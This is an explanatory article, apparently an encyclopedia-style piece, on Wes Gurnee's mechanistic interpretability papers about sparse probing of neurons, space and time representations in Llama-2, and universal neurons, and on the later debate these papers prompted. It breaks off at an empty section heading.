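# Wes Gurnee's research on neurons in language models: sparse probing, space and time, and universal neurons

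## Background: neurons, features and probes

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Wes Gurnee, then a doctoral student at MIT, led three papers on what the internal parts of large language models represent. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven models of the open Pythia family for neurons that track a given property of text, such as being in French, and asked how many neurons a model uses to represent each property. Later that year, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Meta's Llama-2 models and asked whether a system trained only to predict text forms something like an internal map and timeline, or just a mass of correlations. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points to see whether the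 same neurons appear in each.

Gurnee's doctoral adviser was Dimitris Bertsimas, an expert in sparse optimisation (fitting models that may use only a handful of the available variables), who also co-authored the sparse probing and universal neurons papers. Gurnee's thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025), has a chapter on each of the three projects. He later moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, where he co-led *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on the internal representations that a model can put into words.

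Gurnee's research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does by examining its parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. One is to take the network apart and ask what each component does. The other is to start from a concept and look for the component that represents it. Gurnee's papers use both approaches, and both require a clear idea of what a component is.

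### What a neuron does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately and hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. In these papers, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer.

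Each neuron has a fixed list of input weights, one for every coordinate of the residual stream. The layer takes the dot product of these weights with the stream, which measures how far the stream points in that neuron's input direction, and adds a constant called the bias. The result, z, goes through a nonlinear function, whose output is the neuron's activation. GPT-2 and Pythia use the GeLU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The GeLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to near zero. The layer then multiplies a second fixed vector, the neuron's output weights, by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream.

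If the dot product is 3 and the bias is −1, then z is 2, the activation is about 1.95, and the neuron adds nearly twice its output vector. On a token where the dot product is 0, z is −1 and the activation is about −0.16, so the neuron adds very little.

For a whole layer at once, the formula is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream after a rescaling step. Row j of W_in holds the input weights of neuron j, and column j of W_out holds its output vector. The vectors b_in and b_out are learned constants, and σ acts on each entry separately. The layer's output is b_out plus the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation a_j. GPT-2 medium has 24 such layers of 4,096 neurons each, and its residual stream has 1,024 coordinates.

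(Llama-2 and many newer models compute the activation as a product of two readings of the stream, only one of which, the gate, goes through the nonlinearity. A neuron's activation can then be strongly negative, in which case it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. The writing step is otherwise the same.)

There are therefore two ways to study a neuron. One is to run a lot of text through the model and see what makes the neuron fire. The other is to examine how the fixed vector it writes affects later layers and the prediction. The two methods can give different pictures of the same neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and a question about the author of the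 fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron never mentions John. Its output has the same effect in these two cases, although the texts that activate it seem to have little in common.

The nonlinearity is the reason to study single neurons rather than arbitrary directions in a layer's activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts with vectors that no nonlinearity acts on, such as word embeddings. One can multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something different. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate of these vectors to stand for anything.

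Neuron activations cannot be rotated this way without changing what the network computes. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and, for simplicity, use a nonlinearity called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their output is (1, 0). If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes therefore affect the computation in a way that other axes do not, and researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. This is only a reason to look for features along the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues stress that features often fail to line up with the axes even where the basis is privileged.

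In real models, the coordinates of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary, although by the same reasoning they should be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. A coordinate may therefore stand out because of the optimiser, so standing out is poor evidence that it means anything.

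### Features and superposition

What a neuron might represent is usually called a "feature", though the field has no agreed definition of the term. Gurnee and colleagues use it to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as a passage being Python code. Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition that depends less on people, roughly any property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. Something can be a feature in this second sense but not the first, since a network may well represent a property that nobody has named. The human definition suits Gurnee's method because somebody has to label a property before searching for it.

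A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) describes the most famous polysemantic neuron, a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what one considers a single concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that nobody has spotted yet.

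The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. A small case shows how this is possible. Take three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. Draw each feature as an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between neighbours:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the current vector with a feature's arrow gives the reading for that feature. When only A is active, the vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The two negative readings are interference, which is harmless here because a ReLU sets them to zero and leaves A's reading unchanged. When A and B are active together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

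Features can share neurons with little interference if they are rarely active on the same token. If three features are each independently active on 1 per cent of tokens, two or more will be active together on about 0.03 per cent of tokens. If each is active on half of all tokens, two or more will overlap on half of them.

Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained very small networks on artificial data. When five features were all often active, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the network began to pack in more. For three equally important and equally rare features, the triangle above is the best arrangement, and each feature gets two thirds of a dimension by their measure. Packing never helps without a nonlinearity to remove the interference. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over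 to full-sized language models, and the sparse-probing paper set out to test it there.

The triangle relies on negative numbers, which a GeLU neuron can hardly produce, so neurons share features differently. Suppose feature A activates neuron 1, B activates neuron 2, and C activates both. Each neuron is then polysemantic. Neuron 1's activation alone does not distinguish A from C, but the two neurons' activations together do, because A does not activate neuron 2. The only remaining ambiguity is that A and B together look exactly like C, which matters little if A and B almost never occur together.

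Superposition in a layer of neurons produces polysemantic neurons, but finding one does not prove superposition. Cammarata argues that the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the classic evidence, came from architectural problems rather than superposition, made worse by weak interpretability tools.

If features do share neurons, one response is to look for a better set of directions using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns, without labels, to express a layer's activations as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few active at a time. SAEs became a standard tool in the years after Gurnee's first paper, though Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons are just as sparse a basis.

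### Probes, and whether the model uses what they find

For a researcher who already has a feature in mind, a probe is much cheaper than an SAE. The recipe is short. Run the model over examples with known answers, record the activations at some layer, fit a simple model that predicts the answers from the activations, and test it on examples it has not seen. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activations. For a yes-or-no feature the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability. For quantities such as latitude or a year, Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression, which picks the weights W that minimise

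‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A holds the activations for one example, Y holds the true values, and λ sets a penalty that keeps the weights small. The fitted weights are themselves a direction in activation space, a guess at where the model keeps the feature. A k-sparse probe, the tool of the first paper, may give weight to at most k neurons, so it also says which neurons to look at.

Probes are deliberately simple because a powerful one could compute the feature itself from other information in the activations, and we would then learn little about the model from its success. Even a linear probe can do some of this. On the residual stream of Llama-2, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each number it predicts, depending on the size of the model, which is enough to memorise a good deal of its training data.

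Even a simple probe that does well on unseen examples shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information from the model's activations. The model may not use it. At the first layer, for example, the residual stream encodes little more than the current token. With enough labelled examples, a probe could learn from this whether the token begins with a capital letter, even if no later layer used that information. Gurnee and Tegmark stated this caveat when they introduced their method, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues repeated it three years later, when they called linear probes correlational rather than causal.

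To test whether a model relies on a neuron, researchers usually intervene. In an ablation, they fix the neuron's activation, usually at zero, run the model again on the same text, and measure how its predictions change. If the predictions get worse on French text and stay the same elsewhere, the model was relying on that neuron for French. Researchers can also force an activation up, or add a chosen direction to the residual stream, and see whether the output shifts as expected. Ablation also works on large groups of neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

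Interventions can understate or overstate a neuron's importance. If ablating a neuron has no effect, that may only mean that other neurons carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. If setting a neuron to zero has a large effect, the reason may be that the neuron seldom takes that value in normal use, so the change pushes later layers into an unfamiliar state.

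Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give a more general warning in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "significant" brain activity because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues write that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. For a probe, the most obvious alternative is that it would have done about as well on the same network before training.

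## Finding neurons with sparse probes

Each layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons. A researcher can find the one that best tracks French text by trying them all. Finding the best group is harder, because there are about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion sets of three. Combining the neurons that score best on their own may not give the best group, because two of them may carry the same information, while a weaker neuron may supply what the best one lacks. Picking the best k neurons from a whole layer is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

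Gurnee and colleagues therefore began with a crude filter. For each neuron j, they took its average activation on the examples that have the feature and subtracted its average on the examples that lack it:

s_j = (mean of a_j with the feature) − (mean of a_j without it)

They searched only among the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences. One of their search methods, adaptive thresholding, fits a logistic regression to many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, refits on the rest and repeats. A single run can therefore produce probes of every size from 256 neurons down to one.

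The other new method, optimal sparse probing, uses a cutting-plane algorithm to look for the provably best subset of neurons for a k-sparse probe. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of how well each subset could do, tries the subset with the highest estimate, and uses the result to correct the estimates. Each correction is called a "cut". The search can stop once no untried subset has an estimate better than the best result so far.

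The researchers scored each probe by precision, recall and F1. Precision (P) is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a dataset contains 100 French passages and a probe labels 120 passages as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.82.

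The proof of optimality mattered little in practice. With one neuron, the simple difference in means reached an average F1 of 0.832 and optimal sparse probing reached 0.831. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 and 0.902, but the simple method took about 0.3 seconds and the optimal one took 53. The guarantee is also limited, because the researchers ran the optimal search on only the 50 neurons that the filter ranked highest, and the search often hit a one-minute time limit. Eight randomly chosen neurons scored 0.755, so a fairly high F1 alone does not show that a probe has found unusually informative neurons.

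The team probed for more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections. The features included the language of European Parliament speeches, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, LaTeX markup, and facts about people such as their occupation. The seven Pythia models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

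Which neuron a sparse probe selects can depend on the negative examples in its dataset. For the feature "is a politician", the probe may select a neuron for anything political if the negative examples are all other people's names, or a neuron for people if the negative examples are random words.

### Compound words

Pythia's tokenizer splits "social security" into two tokens, although the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. Gurnee and colleagues expected the early layers to join such tokens into units. They also expected to find superposition there, because there are far more common phrases in a language than neurons in a layer. They chose 21 two-word phrases, including "prime factors" and "blood pressure". For each, they collected up to 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase and up to 8,000 in which only the first or only the second word matched.

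Many single neurons distinguished a phrase from similar ones almost perfectly. The researchers then tested these neurons on a much wider range of text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M fired on "prime factors", but also on the fragment "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would have mistaken it for a neuron that responds to German spelling.

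No single neuron was reliable, but a few together were. The researchers found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on other things, sometimes more strongly, yet the sum of the three separated "social security" almost completely from every other token combination they observed. The numbers in this table are invented to show how that can happen:

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
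|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| prime factors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| side effects | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| social club | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every neuron here responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security". A threshold of 5 on the sum still picks out "social security", because few other phrases activate the neurons together.

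The scheme works because no two of the phrases can end at the same token, so a later layer only has to tell single phrases apart. If "prime factors" and "blood pressure" could both end at the same token, the sum would be 8 and the threshold would give a false alarm. A phrase is also either present or absent, and detecting it takes only the current token and the one before, which leaves a clear gap between the two cases. To detect whether a text is French, by contrast, the model has to add up many weak clues, and a little interference could easily be mistaken for evidence.

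The weights supplied some indirect support. Place n mutually exclusive features at equal distances around a circle of radius α, and let one ReLU unit with bias b read back each feature. A unit should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the nearest neighbour, which gives

α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

The solution has a radius of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45 for 5 features, and a radius of 11.3 and a bias of −126 for 50. Crowding should therefore produce large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all seven models, mainly in the first quarter of the layers. They called it only suggestive because the construction has one unit per feature, so no two features share a neuron, and because something else might produce the same weights.

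The researchers also tested whether these results could be explained without superposition, by a layer that has no more features than neurons but whose features point in directions that don't line up with the neurons. In four early layers of Pythia-1B, they compared the 50 best single neurons with the 50 best coordinates after a random linear mixing of the same activations. The neurons predicted the compound words better, so the neuron axes matter.

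The other half of the case, that there are more features than neurons, rests on an argument rather than a count. Gurnee and his coauthors reasoned that GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, probably knows the names of more people than that. This is plausible, but they acknowledged that conclusive proof would require identifying more features than neurons, and they had tested only 21 phrases in layers of 8,192 neurons. They did show directly that several polysemantic neurons can jointly pick out a phrase that none of them picks out alone. Researchers still disagree in 2026 about how common polysemantic neurons are.

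### Context neurons

If phrases are well suited to shared neurons, an important feature that is hard to represent that way might get its own neuron. The team looked for such neurons using context features, which describe a whole passage, such as whether it is in French or is Python code. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage, fitted single-neuron probes (k = 1), and then checked the selected neurons token by token.

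Gurnee and his colleagues found neurons that respond to French, to code in the Go language and to US patent documents, among others. Many programming languages use the word "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia-1B fires on it only in Go code. These neurons may therefore help the model distinguish identical tokens that mean different things in different contexts.

Ablation gave stronger evidence than the probes could. Setting the French neuron in the 70M model to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In the 6.9B model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 per cent. The larger model has more than 40 times as many neurons, so other neurons probably carry much of the same information.

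Gurnee and colleagues thought these neurons were monosemantic but did not claim to have proved it. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. These exceptions could be part of a slightly different feature, but that explanation requires specifying what the feature is. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that no sample of ordinary text would reveal it.

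Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, including Gurnee, followed a neuron of this kind through training in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023). They used snapshots of Pythia-70M that the Pythia project had published from many points in the model's training. The neuron, number 669 in layer 3, separates German from English, and its F1 was already 0.9 by snapshot 13. Fixing the neuron at its average value for English text raised the loss on German by only 0.4 per cent at snapshot 20, but by more than 10 per cent by snapshot 100.

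In the finished model, the neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens and also activates neurons in later layers that recognise and continue particular German phrases. Quirke and colleagues found that the model learned the phrases early, at about the same time as the German neuron, but without depending on it. The dependence grew slowly afterwards and hardly improved the predictions, so it is unclear why it formed. They guess that it stops the phrase detectors from firing by mistake on text in other languages, which would reduce interference from superposition. They deliberately picked phrases for which the German neuron matters, so the result may not hold for German phrases in general.

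They also counted 229 neurons that detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most reached that score around snapshot 10 and lost the ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect at any stage. Probing the model at snapshot 10 would therefore have found many neurons that detected German well but that the model barely used.

### The effect of scale

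Larger models have more neurons to dedicate to individual features, and Gurnee and colleagues found that, on average, they used fewer neurons to represent each feature. The pattern did not hold for every feature. Programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons in larger models, but parts of speech and compound words needed about as many at every size. For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models had the sparsest representation.

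They suggested that two processes were at work. Models may learn features roughly in order of usefulness, so that only large models learn the rarer facts. A large model may also split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

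### What a good score can hide

A neuron can score well on a probing dataset and still respond to more than the feature being tested. The paper's clearest example is a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 on the probing dataset, where the negative examples were random tokens from elsewhere in the papers. But when the researchers counted every activation, fewer than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

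Probing for athletes went wrong in a similar way. A dataset of names led to neurons that seemed to represent baseball players, basketball players and so on. But when the team averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, most turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron's feature is broader than the label, or that the neuron is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature. For example, one neuron in Pythia-6.9B had high precision but low recall for verbs, and inspection showed that it fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. A neuron's effect on the model's output can also help refine an interpretation. Neurons that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence mostly raise the probability of capitalised words, but they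 also raise the probability of "amazon" and "wordpress", presumably because a full stop can be part of a web address.

Distinguishing superposition from composition is harder. Suppose a probe predicts a feature poorly with one neuron (k = 1) but well with three (k = 3). The three may be polysemantic neurons that represent the feature jointly, as with "social security". But if the feature is "living female footballer", they may be monosemantic neurons for living people, women and football. When a feature is a union of separate types, such as kinds of athlete, checking whether only one neuron fires at a time can help distinguish the two cases. This check does not help with the footballer, because all three neurons should fire together.

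The team looked for a neuron that marks false statements and found none. Accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 per cent. The team suspected that even this probe was detecting unexpected endings rather than falsehood. They did find neurons that tracked people's gender, their occupation and whether they were alive, but ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about those facts.

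Gurnee and colleagues noted that a probe cannot detect a feature that the model builds up over several layers, and that it may skip an important neuron because another one duplicates it. They improvised most of the follow-up checks for each feature, which took a lot of work. All seven models came from one family, and the features were all yes-or-no or converted to that form. The researchers expected their basic findings to carry over to GPT-4, then the leading model, but had no way to check.

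### Sparse probes and sparse autoencoders

By 2025 many researchers had moved on from studying single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components", citing polysemantic neurons as a main reason. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find cleaner units, called latents. Sparse probing can test whether they do, because the same method works on latents as on neurons.

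In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, 30 of them from Gurnee's sparse probing work, including the datasets for all 21 compound words. They ran the text through Google's Gemma-2-9B, ranked the SAE latents by difference in class means, much as Gurnee's team had ranked neurons, and fitted probes to the top 16 or 128 latents. They compared these probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, applied to the model's ordinary activations.

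To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final test results. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall than without SAE probes. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy. Individually, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2 per cent of datasets.

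One latent seemed to represent the compound word "living room", with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When the researchers translated the passages into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent did not fire on the French phrase, so it had been responding to the English words more than the idea. Another latent, which seemed to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's, fired mainly on punctuation, because the machine-written samples more often ended in a full stop. The paper-title neuron had the same problem. Although an SAE is trained without labels, a bad set of labelled examples can still mislead researchers when they interpret its latents.

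Kantamneni and colleagues showed that SAEs add little to an ordinary dense probe, which can use every coordinate of the model's activations. They did not compare k latents with k neurons, so their results are weaker evidence about neurons than they may seem.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that comparison by using sparse probing as one of eight measures of SAE quality, which it applied to more than 200 SAEs. A good SAE is supposed to give each concept its own latent, so a probe with k = 1 should do well on it. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on every SAE clearly beat a probe restricted to the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65. That is a weak baseline, since the residual stream has, in principle, no privileged basis. MLP neurons would have been a stronger one. The measure also did little to distinguish between SAE designs.

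In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested how reliable SAEBench's sparse probing measure is. The original version used five datasets. At k = 1, two SAEs had to differ by 0.035 in accuracy before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart. A later version with the 113 datasets cut that difference to 0.004. This version was the most reliable of the measures Chanin tested, but it was still weak at ranking variants of the same design.

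Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Probe scores tended to rise with SAE quality, but they levelled off too early. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

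## Reading space and time from Llama-2

Every feature in the sparse-probing study was either present or absent. Gurnee and Tegmark looked in Llama-2 for quantities, such as a city's latitude or the year of a person's death.

### Six datasets

The researchers built six datasets that pair names with coordinates or dates. The places around the world come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include cities, buildings and natural features such as the Caspian Sea. They dropped places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, because a model might know nothing about them. The historical figures are roughly the 350 best-known people to die in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines were published in the *New York Times* in the 2010s.

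Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, when the model has processed the whole name. For each layer they fitted a ridge regression to the coordinates or dates, then tested it on other names. The table gives R² on those test names for the layer 60 per cent of the way through each model. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

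| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

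The nonlinear probes, small neural networks with 256 hidden neurons, were little more accurate than the linear ones. Accuracy rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It also rose with model size, and the relative gain was largest for New York City, where many of the names are obscure schools, churches and bridges.

Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy surprisingly far, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat less. Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations "fairly robust" to prompting, a generous description given the effect of the random tokens. For headlines, probing the activations at an added full stop worked better than probing them at the last word, perhaps because the model gathers a summary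 of the sentence there.

### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves. Suppose that Llama-2 has no map, only a separate feature for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. With three countries, a probe could learn these weights:

latitude = 46 × France + 36 × Japan − 10 × Brazil

longitude = 2 × France + 138 × Japan − 53 × Brazil

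Given Kyoto, this probe would output 36° N, 138° E, the middle of Japan and only a couple of hundred kilometres off. Its predictions would look like a map even though the model represented only which country each place is in. The geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

A high R² cannot rule this out. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) predicted the coordinates of the same world places by assigning each one the average position of its country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes achieved.

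A better test is to leave a country out of the probe's training data. If the Japan feature is unrelated to the others and no Japanese place appears in training, the probe won't learn to give that feature any weight, so it should place Kyoto near the average of all the training locations. Gurnee and Tegmark left out each country in turn and measured the proximity error, which is the share of all predictions that fall closer to a place's true location than the probe's prediction for that place. Chance level is 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.071 with the country included to 0.164 without it.

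The probe usually put a country missing from its training data in the right direction from the centre of that data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that Llama-2 represents relative position and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees. They admitted that a hierarchy of membership features could produce the same result. If Llama-2 has a feature for East Asia, for example, a probe can learn from China and Korea that this feature means "far to the east" and move Japan in that direction too.

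The probes generalized better for dates. Leaving a century of historical figures out of training raised the 70B model's error only from 0.115 to 0.119, though training on the centuries on either side makes the task much easier. Probes also generalized fairly well to kinds of place left out of training, which suggests that cities and landmarks share one set of coordinates.

Barenholtz later tried a harder version of the test on the 7B model, leaving out whole continents. The probe then did worse than guessing the average. When the Americas were left out, its typical error in longitude was about 150 degrees. In another test, however, Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what remained. Within countries, its predictions still correlated at about 0.5 with true latitude and longitude. Llama-2 therefore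 holds some location information finer than the country, although features for provinces and regions might be enough to supply it.

### Space and time neurons

None of these tests shows that Llama-2 uses what the probes found, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found several that respond strongly to where a place is or when something happened, and called them space neurons and time neurons. These neurons formed without any labels, because they helped the model predict text. They are better evidence that the model uses this information than a probe's accuracy is, but they don't show what the information helps it predict.

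One experiment used a time neuron in the 7B model, number 3610 in layer 19, whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would indicate the decade. They then fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values, which changed the predicted decade for all three works they report (a song, a film and a book). The neuron can clearly influence the predicted date, but three examples are little evidence of how often it does so, or of whether it reaches the necessary values in ordinary text.

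They also ablated two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which the loss rose most. All ten for one space neuron concern climate, and in seven of them the next token is a code from the Köppen climate classification. For the other space neuron, the next word is often "Europe". Only two of the ten contexts for neuron 3610 require the model to complete a year, and most of the others require a song or album title. A release date might help the model choose a title, but a neuron that responds to pop music could produce the same list.

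The ten worst-affected contexts in a large body of text will probably look striking for any neuron with a recognisable topic. In the sparse-probing study, Gurnee's team compared the French neuron's average effect on French with its effect on other languages. The space and time neurons needed a similar comparison, between text that depends on places or dates and text that does not.

### The dispute over "world models"

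Gurnee and Tegmark wrote in the first version of the abstract that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the announcement on X, Gurnee wrote of "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2". New Savanna's *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces the announcement.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected almost at once in *muddles about models*, accepting the results but arguing that a correlation with location is not a representation of it. Simpler methods had recovered rough geography from text years earlier, and the published map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Ernest Davis, who has written a book on AI with Marcus, suggested asking the model how far one of the misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one. If the model relies on the map, its answer should be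 wrong in the same way, and Davis bet "very long odds" that it would not be. He also complained that longitude on this map runs from −180 to 180 degrees without the two ends meeting.

The cities plotted in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem, because each dot on the map is a probe's estimate and the error may come from the probe. A model with a good internal map could fail Davis's test for the same reason. The complaint about longitude applies to the numbers that Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict, since a linear probe for degrees cannot join 180° east to 180° west, however the model represents them. But Davis was right that a language model should use its world model, and the paper had little evidence that Llama-2 did.

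Gurnee and Tegmark made the abstract more cautious for the 2024 ICLR conference. They had first contrasted superficial statistics with "a coherent model of the data generating process", and they changed this to "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". They also no longer claimed literal world models, only the "basic ingredients of a world model". The experiments support the new wording much better.

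Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to answer the criticism by editing the representation. They gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". In layer 12, they shifted the activation at the city's last token so that a probe's estimate moved closer to the true location. The model's accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points. When they moved the estimate farther away, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

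Chen and colleagues think the gain was tiny because the model was already close to its best. The large drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because there is no limit to how far an estimate can move from the truth, and 80 steps in that direction may simply have ruined the activation. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

In another, more specific experiment, they edited GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo until the probe decoded them as Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan, China and South Korea. The shift was too small to change the classifier's answer, but it was in the direction one would expect if position affects what later layers compute. They also found that nonlinear probes clearly outperformed linear ones in the two models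 they studied, unlike in Llama-2.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied the positions of objects in synthetic data rather than geography. They also combined probes with interventions, and concluded that language models encode linear models of space.

### Coordinates from word statistics

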